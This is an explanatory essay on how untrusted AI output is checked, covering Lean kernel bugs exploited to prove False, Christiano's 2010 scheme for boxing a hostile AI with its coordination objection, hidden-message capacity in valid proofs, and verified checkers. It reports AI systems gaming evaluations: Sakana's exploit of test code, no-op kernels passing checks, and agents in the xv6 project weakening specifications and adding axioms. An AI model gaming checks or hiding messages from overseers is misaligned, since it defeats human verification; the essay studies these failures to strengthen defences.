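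On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers fixed it one hour after the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Version 4.32.2 came out the same day. This bug was more serious than Hulin's because it also worked against Comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its notes.

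The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained twelve related changes. Lean (2026) describes five of them as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five bugs could get a false theorem past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as Nanoda.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published another very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the blue ticks that Lean's editor displays for a correct proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a flaw in a function that extracts part of a string. The company came across the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw was outside Lean's kernel and was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

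Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. According to Lean (2026), it blocked three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

### How the flaws worked

The Collatz file exploited the way Lean's kernel handled nested type definitions. A family tree, for example, might be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees, so the tree type appears inside a list within its own definition. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. The conversion dropped any part of the original that the helper type didn't use, so the kernel never checked that part. Lean's front end, which processes what users write, does check those parts, so a file had to bypass it by running a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

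The first of the September bugs involved a cache. The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones, so it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. The cache grouped expressions that the test had matched. The kernel would therefore accept that A equals C if it had already compared A with B and B with C, and reject it otherwise. Accepting it was correct, but the same comparison could now give different results within one file. OpenAI's agent used this to build a definition whose stated type disagreed with what it computed, and derived False from the mismatch.

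The second bug was in the safeguard that stops people from extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so if one proof contained the number 0 and another contained 1, extracting the numbers would let people prove that 0 equals 1. When the kernel couldn't work out whether an expression was a statement, it should have rejected the input, but it assumed that the expression wasn't a statement and allowed the extraction.

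The third flaw was in the runtime, the software underneath Lean that manages its memory. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so enough references could make it overflow and wrap around. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this was enough to produce a proof of False. The counter now freezes when it overflows.

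The table shows how these flaws affected two other checkers. Lean4Lean is a version of the kernel written in Lean itself.

| Flaw | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type | Not affected, but an older version accepted the Collatz file because of a different bug | Affected |
| Cache that depended on the order of questions | Rejected both of the agent's false proofs | Not reported |
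| Skipped safeguard | Accepted the false proof | Believed not affected |
| Counter overflow | Not affected | Uses the same runtime |

### Why two checkers can fail together

In 2025 Rute suggested that people who want extra assurance run several external checkers. If each of two checkers accepts one invalid file in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, a random invalid file has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both.

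A guesser that can work on one checker at a time needs about 1,000 attempts to find a file that passes the first. If it can then keep the part that worked and vary the rest, it needs about 1,000 more to pass the second, for a total of about 2,000 rather than a million. The finished file will pass both checkers every time until somebody fixes one of the bugs.

The Collatz file combined two bugs. Lean's kernel skipped one part of a definition, so that part could contain anything. Nanoda did check it, but the version in use was a week old and failed to check a type name. The part Lean skipped held an expression that this version of Nanoda would wrongly accept.

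Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean, so the current version of Nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. Either way, attackers can use a published fix to find the bug in copies that haven't been updated.

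Two checkers can also share a mistake. Lean4Lean had the nested-type bug because its code for such types is a port of the official kernel's, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Another checker, nanobruijn, began as a copy of Nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*. A file that exploits a shared fault gets past both checkers, so the second check adds no protection against it.

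Even separately written code can go wrong in the same place, as Lean and Nanoda did with the skipped safeguard. One reason may be that Lean has no complete, independent description of what its kernel should accept. When Nanoda and the official kernel disagreed on a small point, in *Lean Kernel Arena* Breitner (2026) recommended copying the official kernel because there was "not much more to rely on for a specification". A checker that copies the official kernel's behaviour may copy its mistakes too.

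The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for these programs, gives some idea of the overlap. By late November it had 36 entries and 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some declined to process a few. The other nine each accepted at least one, and six of those accepted the same file. These tests can only measure resistance to known tricks, and an attacker would be looking for a new one.

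### More kernels, a smaller kernel or a verified one

After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote that "this is going to keep happening" and that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs, in a comment quoted by Brossard (2026) in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. He proposes having many kernels and letting everybody attack them. Lean (2026) had already argued in slides from June that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. Anyone can submit a kernel to the arena, and new invalid proofs are especially welcome.

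The record since July mostly supports this. Nanoda rejected the exploits based on the cache, and its up-to-date version would have stopped the Collatz file. Running a second checker also takes little processor time. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, and Nanoda takes 16. But if every checker must agree, a fault in any of them can block a valid proof. Lean4Lean rejected 7 of the arena's 150 valid proofs. Somebody has to spend time investigating a wrong rejection, but that is a much smaller problem than accepting an invalid proof.

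Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws a different lesson in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Lean's kernel handles complicated type definitions and recursive functions itself. In Isabelle and the related HOL Light, programs outside the kernel build such definitions out of simpler ones, and the kernel checks only the simple steps. So a bug in those programs, like a bug in a Lean tactic, can't make a false theorem pass. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long, and researchers have built a version with a machine-checked proof of soundness.

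Lean's history is good evidence for this view. *Lean4Lean* (2024) found no reports of soundness bugs in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, and linked the soundness bugs in Lean 4 to features its developers had added to the kernel. The Collatz bug fits the pattern. Paulson doesn't claim that a small kernel is safe, though. He points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and says another could turn up tomorrow.

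A smaller kernel also makes long computations slower. Lean's kernel can carry them out directly, while HOL Light has to justify each step as a separate inference. And a kernel of any size depends on the software beneath it. The counter overflow, for example, was in Lean's runtime. Lean 4.34.0 also can't be built with older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because errors in those versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

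Mario Carneiro is trying to prove that the kernel is correct. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so Carneiro can use Lean to prove theorems about its code, and he has proved parts of it correct. The work has already exposed one soundness bug. But the proof evidently didn't cover the code that the Collatz file exploited, since Lean4Lean had the same fault. A complete proof would also need to show that Lean's rules are consistent. Mathematicians have an argument for this on paper, but as of January nobody had formalised it, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

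These approaches can be combined. A small kernel is easier to verify and easier for others to reimplement, and a verified kernel is still useful as one of several.

### A guesser that looks for faults

Lean's developers point out that all three of OpenAI's exploits needed deliberately constructed input. Someone who writes ordinary Lean code and checks only their own work would be very unlikely to trigger one. The fixes came quickly, and anyone who has kept a proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel. The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did so in November, two months after version 4.34.0, and used several independently written checkers.

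This is a good defence of Lean as a tool for mathematicians, but a weaker one of a kernel that judges an AI system's output, because the system may produce input that people wouldn't. Suppose one invalid proof in a billion happens to trigger a bug that gets it accepted. A model that submits a million invalid proofs without looking for the bug has about one chance in a thousand of getting one accepted. But a model that reads the kernel's public source code and tests its ideas on a private copy may succeed on its first submission.

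The danger therefore grows with the guesser's ability. A better draft model or branch predictor only saves more time, but a model that is better at finding proofs is probably also better at finding bugs in the checker. Training that rewards whatever the kernel accepts can push a model to look for bugs, most strongly when the statement is false, because exploiting a bug is then the only way to get the reward.

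The Collatz file was public for three days before anyone identified the bug, even though few mathematicians would believe its conclusion. A false proof of something everybody expected to be true could go unnoticed for much longer.

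## Christiano's 2010 proposal for using a hostile AI

Even with a flawless kernel, a hostile guesser has some power, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the guesser chooses which one people receive. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, looked for a way to remove that choice.

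In Christiano's thought experiment, an AI far more intelligent than all human scientists together wants to destroy civilisation. It can communicate only through a filter, and people decide what the filter lets out. They can bargain with the AI because they can either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can't affect ours, and it cares about being released more than anything else. They can also create as many new AIs of this kind as they like.

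The filter handles only problems whose answers a program can check. Christiano's main example was finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a valid proof could still do harm

The simplest filter lets out any valid proof and blocks everything else. Christiano rejected it because a valid proof might also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The commenter jimrandomh described the danger as an answer's "degrees of freedom besides correctness", all of which the AI can use against its readers.

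Christiano had touched on this in his previous post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, which proposed running the AI in encrypted form so that nothing could get out except an answer that passed a test. If a problem has only one right answer, the AI can only give that answer or stay silent, but if there are several, it can influence people by choosing among them.

### Two questions per digit

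The remedy is a filter that reports only whether the AI found a valid proof. The AI has a fixed time to submit one, say ten minutes, and the filter always reports exactly when that time is up. This prevents the AI from sending a message through its timing, which a draft model can do.

People can then recover a whole proof by asking repeated questions. Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the AIs can find exactly three proofs of some theorem: 0110, 1011 and 1100. People ask one AI for a proof of length 1, a new AI for a proof of length 2, and so on. The first three AIs fail and the fourth succeeds, so the shortest proof the AIs can find has four digits.

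They ask the next AI for a four-digit proof that starts with 0, and it succeeds. Another fails to find one that starts with 00, so the second digit must be 1. The next fails with 010, so the third digit is also 1, and the last succeeds with 0110. These eight questions, two per digit, have identified the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short.

People release each AI that succeeds and destroy each one that fails, even if its task was impossible. An AI can't fake success, because the filter reports a proof only if it is valid. If an AI fakes failure, people destroy it. Christiano argued that an AI that cares most about its release will therefore always submit a proof if it can, and that no AI can influence which proof comes out.

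### Eighty questions for a trillion digits

At ten minutes per question, this method would take about 38 million years to recover a proof with a trillion digits. Christiano also sketched a version that needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

The first 40 questions find the length by binary search, since 2^40 is about a trillion. The next 40 deal with the number of proofs of that length. People add random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible strings. For example, a constraint might require an even number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions. If there are N valid proofs, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints, so 20 constraints reduce a million proofs to about one.

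Nobody knows N in advance, so a second binary search finds the largest number of constraints that the AIs can still satisfy. With a trillion digits, that number is at most about a trillion, so the search again takes 40 questions. In the final round, the filter lets the proof itself through. If only one proof meets all the constraints, the AI has no choice about which to send. Christiano's sketch can leave two such proofs, but he thought a careful version could make that risk negligible. The result is a random valid proof instead of the first one in order.

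### The objection that the AIs could coordinate

The proposal depends on the AIs never failing on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected that AIs in similar situations could predict each other's decisions and act together without contact.

In the example with three proofs, suppose that only 1100 contains a harmful message. The AIs asked to find proofs starting with 0 and 10 both fail on purpose, giving up their release. The other two find a proof starting with 110 and then 1100, so people receive the harmful proof. Nobody can tell that 0110 was available.

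The 80-question version is just as vulnerable. If the AIs fail every question about constraints, the second search ends with no constraints, and the last AI can send any proof of the chosen length.

Jimrandomh replied that such a deal offers nothing to an AI that ranks its own release above everything else. Christiano agreed, and said he would even let the AIs talk to each other. Another commenter, nshepperd, then described a deal that might appeal to the AIs. They could hold out for a proof whose hidden content leads people to free an AI that serves a compromise between all the AIs' goals. Christiano accepted that this would defeat the scheme if the AIs valued such a future more than their release. He wanted AIs that value the reward now more than world domination later, such as one whose only goal is to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible.

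Building an AI with such a goal may be hard too. The commenter DanArmak pointed out that an AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent has to keep its goal intact, which might be the hardest part of making any AI safe.

Vladimir Nesov asked why people would need so many questions if the AIs have an incentive to be honest, since people could just ask for the shortest proof. Christiano answered that people can only punish lies they can detect. The filter can detect when an AI falsely claims to have a proof, but not when it falsely claims that a proof is the shortest.

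### Why Christiano withdrew the proposal

Wei Dai (2012) returned to the discussion with a puzzle, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, that weakened the reply about incentives. In it, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Which of them controls the universe depends on a digit of pi that neither has computed yet. The winner will be able to make either 10^10 of its own favourite object or 10^20 of the other's.

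Before computing the digit, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will hand over control, since each would then have a 50% chance of 10^20 instead of 10^10. Once the digit is known, the winner gains nothing by keeping the agreement. The puzzle is whether the winner should keep it anyway.

The AIs behind the filter could be in a similar position. They might commit to cooperating before any of them knows which ones will have to sacrifice themselves. An AI that keeps such commitments would fail on purpose, even with nothing left to gain. Christiano replied that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that "this scheme doesn't work". He added a note to the post saying the same.

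Nobody has shown that such AIs would coordinate. Readers of Wei Dai's puzzle disagreed about the right decision. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes work in 2013 on a variant of the puzzle, with many of the ideas coming from Christiano. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how agents with different values might cooperate without any contact.

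But the scheme needed an argument that the AIs would not coordinate, and Christiano had no way to prove what a rational agent would do. The filter checks every success exactly but cannot verify failures. Checking successes also requires a sound proof checker. Jimrandomh told a doubtful reader that bug-free proof checkers already existed, which looks too optimistic after the kernel flaws of 2026.

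### Measuring the remaining freedom

The failure of the incentive argument doesn't affect Christiano's starting point, that a guesser has power if it can choose among valid answers. This remaining freedom can be measured in bits. If N answers would pass the check, the guesser and an accomplice can number them in advance, and the guesser can send any of N messages by submitting the answer with that number. One answer therefore carries up to log2 N bits, which is 3 bits when eight answers are acceptable and about 1.6 for the three proofs in the example.

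Real proofs leave far more room. Suppose a proof contains 20 lemmas that could come in any order. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 61 bits, enough for seven letters at 8 bits each. If the proof also has 100 variables and 16 equally natural names for each, the choice of names can carry another 400 bits, or 50 letters, and the kernel accepts every version.

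The guessers in the earlier cases differ greatly by this measure:

| Guesser | What it can choose among answers that pass | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Nothing, since the program determines the committed results | 0 |
| Draft model, greedy decoding | Nothing, apart from near-ties | 0 |
| Colouring program, 20 separate pieces | Which way round to colour each piece | 20 |
| Prover, in the example above | Order of lemmas and names of variables | 461 |

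A large model that samples its tokens can produce many different texts, but the draft model still doesn't choose between them, because a trusted program makes the random draws and the acceptance rule fixes each text's probability. The table leaves out side channels, such as packet sizes and the cache traces that Spectre reads.

A model that writes programs usually has even more freedom than a prover. Besides names and order, it can choose the method, the running time and what the program does in any situation the specification leaves open.

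The number of bits limits how much the guesser can choose, but even a small choice can do a lot of harm. If exactly two bridge designs pass a test and one has a weakness that the test doesn't detect, a single bit is enough to select the weak one. Removing the choice doesn't make the answers good, either. Christiano gives the example of a test for cancer cures in which almost everything that passes would also wipe out humanity, so even a cure picked at random would almost certainly do so.

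### Requiring one particular answer

A checker can remove the freedom to choose among correct answers by accepting only one, called the canonical answer. This is easy for two-colourings. If the lowest-numbered point in each piece must be red, a graph with 20 pieces has one acceptable colouring instead of about a million, and the checker needs only one extra check per piece.

This is much harder for proofs. Oscar Cunningham suggested in the comments that the AI should submit a proof together with a second proof that no shorter proof exists. The filter would check both and release only the first. People would then no longer have to trust the AI when it reports a failure. But Christiano replied that the second proof would probably be too long for anyone to check, however intelligent the AI was.

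*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies this problem in general. In its protocols, an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a checker, and even a hostile prover has only a small chance of making the checker accept any answer except the canonical one. The paper gives such a protocol for matching up the points of two graphs that have the same structure but different labels. The prover shows that its matching comes first in order by proving that certain related graphs differ in structure, which takes only a fixed number of rounds.

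They also proved that the same is unlikely to be possible for NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose answers are easy to check. A protocol with a fixed number of rounds for any of them would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that many levels of difficulty that researchers believe to be distinct would be the same. A longer exchange would work, but the known method requires an extraordinarily powerful prover. For some problems that computers can already solve efficiently, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which checking that an answer is canonical takes less time than finding it.

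### Letting less through

People can also discard the proof and keep only the fact that the kernel accepted it, which is at most one bit of information. They would then learn that the theorem is true but not why, and couldn't recheck the proof if someone later found a flaw in the kernel.

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Yudkowsky, presents a dialogue about a system of this kind. One speaker accepts that it might be safe but considers it nearly useless for AI safety research, where the hard part is working out which theorems to prove. If the AI also suggests the theorems, it again has a wide choice of what to output. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where people have long lists of precisely stated open problems.

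Alternatively, a trusted program could tidy up the answer before anyone sees it. Sorting the lemmas and renaming the variables would remove all 461 bits in the example, but the program couldn't easily undo the choice of one method of proof over another.

Cryptographers face a similar problem with digital signatures. *Deterministic Signatures, Subliminal channels and Hardware wallets* (2014) explains that many schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, which lets a dishonest signing device hide messages in valid signatures. For example, the device can usually make a signature end in a particular byte by trying about 256 random numbers. Some schemes avoid this by allowing only one valid signature per message. Others can use a "reverse firewall", a separate device that alters outgoing messages to remove anything hidden in them. But *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum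 world* (Niot, 2025) notes that such firewalls are hard to design for practical secure connections.

A limit on length is simpler, because an answer of 1,000 bytes can't carry more than 8,000 bits, whatever the guesser does. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Davidad, 2023) proposes limiting and penalising the complexity of an AI's plans for this reason. But a length limit also excludes good answers that are long. Even a limit of a million lines would have ruled out the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million.

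## Programs accepted on proofs and programs accepted on tests

A program written by a model can do more damage than a proof written by one, because people run programs. Anyone who receives a program from an untrusted author, human or machine, has to decide whether to accept it before running it on real data. The strongest basis for accepting it is a machine-checked proof about the program, but far more often people accept a program because it passes some tests.

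### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run machine code from a stranger. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a precise list of what a program may do, such as which parts of memory it may read. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the recipient's computer goes through it instruction by instruction and works out a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes this formula.

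Suppose a program looks up entry n in a table of 100 entries. The instruction that reads the table adds to the formula the condition that n is between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that point. If the program tests n first and skips the lookup when n is out of range, the proof takes a line or two. If n could be any number and the program doesn't test it, no proof exists and the recipient rejects the program.

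The recipient derives the formula from the code it is about to run, so an author can't get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a proof about a harmless one. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy.

The check happens once, so the program needs no safety checks while it runs. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on incoming network packets to decide which ones to pass to an application. The filters, hand-written in machine code, ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters for BPF, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

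The program's author has the harder job because every loop, for instance, needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round, and finding one can be very difficult. Necula thought this way of producing proofs was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped compilers could generate the proofs instead. The policy covers only safety, so a filter that discarded every packet the application wanted would still pass.

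### Keel, a verified checker for Linux

Linux lets users load programs written for eBPF, BPF's successor, into its kernel. A built-in verifier first checks that each program uses memory safely and always finishes. Programmers don't have to supply a proof, but the verifier rejects many safe programs because it tracks each value separately.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. If the first takes up u bytes, the second starts at byte u and may use at most the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks only that the second record's start and length are each between 0 and 800. It calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

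An earlier system called BCF uses proof-carrying code for such cases. The verifier writes a formula describing what would be unsafe, here that u is between 0 and 800 and the second record ends beyond byte 800. An untrusted solver outside the operating-system kernel searches for a proof that this is impossible. In this example, it finds a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes, whose main step cancels u and −u. A checker inside the kernel goes through the steps, and if they are all valid, the verifier allows the program to write the record.

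BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C, and nobody had proved it correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. In one type of proof step, the checker accepted any equation it was given. Another type used a rule that is true for ordinary whole numbers but not for computer arithmetic. For example, 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. With these values, the rule produces a false statement. Since anything follows from a false statement, Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every formula. An unsafe program could use this certificate to pass a safety check.

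Keel replaces this checker and comes with machine-checked proofs of three properties, which hold for any certificate, however hostile:

- Keel accepts a certificate only if the formula really is impossible to satisfy.
- It never misuses memory, and it releases all the memory it reserves.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

The third property stops a guesser from tying up the checker with a small certificate that takes too long to process. Keel starts with time and memory budgets proportional to the length of the input. It deducts what each variable-length operation will use before running it, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out.

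Checking is very fast in practice. About 98.6% of the test certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds each to check. The others were larger and took a median of 55 microseconds, half as long as with the old checker.

Keel is a proof checker with about 6,600 lines of C. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write Keel and the proofs about its code, and Lean checked every one of those proofs. The two largest show that the code matches its mathematical description and stays within its budgets. Together they have 65,261 lines, about ten for each line of code. Users still have to trust the compiler and the verifier that writes the formula to be proved. If the verifier writes the wrong formula, Keel will still check the proof correctly, but the proof will be of the wrong claim.

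### The xv6 operating-system kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified an entire operating-system kernel. They chose xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, and had agents powered by Claude write the proofs in Rocq. The operating-system kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof development has 1,597,440, or 240 for each line of code. Less than half of the development is about the operating-system kernel itself:

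| Part of the development | Lines |
|---|---|
| The operating-system kernel | 724,667 |
| User programs, such as the command shell | 263,801 |
| Hardware rules and proof methods not specific to xv6 | 265,349 |
| Files generated by tools, such as the hardware model | 331,166 |
| Tests and other material | 12,457 |
| Total | 1,597,440 |

The first row alone gives a ratio of 109 to 1.

By the main theorem, a user who types `echo hello world` can see only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages in reply. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their work, and through power cuts and restarts. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled program, so unlike Keel's proofs, it doesn't depend on the compiler.

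A system that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show that one process can't obtain another's private data, so it wouldn't rule out an attack like Spectre.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the operating-system kernel and one in a text-search program. It also exposed a bug in the official hardware model and another in a tool that translates the model into Lean. Some of the xv6 bugs would have been hard to find by testing. For example, after xv6 loaded a new program, a processor could keep running leftover instructions from an old one. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, where this never happens.

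The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. The surviving records show that Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, almost one for each line of xv6. The median prompt was 13 words long. In the long ones, they mostly told the agents which abstractions to use.

The agents were good at proving clearly stated theorems but bad at deciding what to state. They described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks and couldn't finish the proofs until the researchers made them introduce files and directories as concepts. When specifications and proofs were in the same file, agents often changed a specification to make its proof easier. One agent got stuck on a bug it hadn't recognised, so it changed xv6's code and added an axiom to get around the problem.

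A theorem about power cuts turned out to be vacuous. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about whether files would survive. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. But the meaning of the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines of the official hardware model. People have to understand both, and the definitions alone are more than two thirds as long as the program.

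For comparison, Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009. They reported about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The xv6 proof took two researchers 102 days, little more than half a person-year, and it covers more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that seL4's proof is for a single processor core and leaves out devices that access memory directly.

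The larger number of lines doesn't mean that xv6 was harder to verify, since the whole development was about half as long when an agent later translated it into Lean.

### Flaws outside a proof

lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged both times, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

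*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to look for faults. Claude, which hadn't been told that the code was verified, set up 16 fuzzers that ran it more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two flaws outside it.

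The first bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no specification. A 156-byte file can be labeled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. When lean-zip opened such a file, it tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which lean-zip needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it had only 64 bits for the sum. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The program could then read much more data into that space and overwrite whatever came next in memory. The proofs couldn't rule this out because they assume the runtime works.

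The flaw that Trail of Bits found in Lean's string function was also a mismatch between the logic and the software. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof about a program that uses the function relies on the definition, not on the compiled code that the user runs.

### What a passing test establishes

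Most software has no specification precise enough for a proof, so people test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. If a program always behaves the same way on the same input, a test establishes whether it handles that input correctly, but doesn't guarantee that it will handle the untested inputs it meets in use.

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are (3, 5), (2, 9) and (4, 4). A program that always returns the second number passes all three. Adding (7, 1) would expose this mistake, but ruling out every mistake with tests alone would mean testing every pair. There are 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

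Random tests are good at finding common errors. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. But a program that is wrong on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass all 300.

Freivalds' check of a matrix product doesn't have this weakness, because any wrong product fails the check for at least half of the possible random columns. A wrong program has no such minimum failure rate, and a hostile author can make the rate as low as they like. For example, a program could behave correctly unless its input contains a particular 64-bit password, which random tests would practically never hit.

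### Programs that fooled the test

A program that runs in the same memory as the software that tests it can also interfere with the test. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to write faster programs for graphics processors, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts couldn't confirm. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

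*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one way a program can pass such a check without doing any work. The testing software computes the right answer and leaves it in memory. The submitted program does nothing, but the memory set aside for its output happens to be the memory that still holds that answer. The testing software then reads its own answer and marks the program correct. The program also appears extremely fast, because doing nothing takes almost no time. A search that keeps the fastest program to pass the test will therefore favour a program like this if it finds one.

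Sakana AI later released a tougher set of tests to close such loopholes, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. But the problem was still unsolved in 2026, when *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, described live programming competitions whose testing code was public. Some submissions manipulated the timer, and some received physically impossible scores. Running each submission on a separate machine that returns only its output would block the memory trick, just as it protects Lean from files that run code when opened.

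### Patches that pass but shouldn't

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, even if it doesn't interfere with them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a coding agent writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which counts as correct if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens those tests in two steps. It first generates tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then produces plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

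Some of those patches may have been correct, because a test can also be too strict. Before the main evaluation, an inspection of all 500 problems found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference solution, so a different but equally good patch could have failed them. The researchers revised or removed these tests, but others like them may remain. As with proof checkers, though, rejecting a correct patch does much less harm than accepting a wrong one.

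Coding agents often write their own tests, so the untrusted model supplies part of the check on its own work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 problems to measure how well such tests tell right patches from wrong ones. It notes that tests can correctly fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference solution, yet still accept wrong patches and reject right ones. A model trained on examples selected using the results also became better at writing patches.

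Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, require more of a patch than passing the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Poor style was a common reason, but some patches broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

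The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches in the study, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. METR's estimate of one half already allows for this. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's agents may well do better. The agents in the study also couldn't revise their patches in response to comments, as human contributors usually can.

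### What stronger checks cost

Tests are the easiest check to repeat, but each additional test covers only one more input. Making them stronger also takes careful human work, such as inspecting 500 problems for tests that were too strict. Fuzzing takes less human work because it mostly looks for crashes, so nobody has to work out the right answers. The fuzzers for lean-zip ran for about 19 hours. But a program that produces a wrong answer without crashing can still pass fuzzing.

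Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to test, and it is the only one of these checks that can show whether a patch is what the maintainers wanted. But an expert has to spend time on every patch, and experts disagree with each other.

A proof covers every input, but most of the work comes at the start. For xv6, the subscriptions cost at most 45 cents per line of code, so the researchers' time was probably the main expense. They had to work out what the system should do, state it precisely and notice when a theorem didn't mean what they thought.

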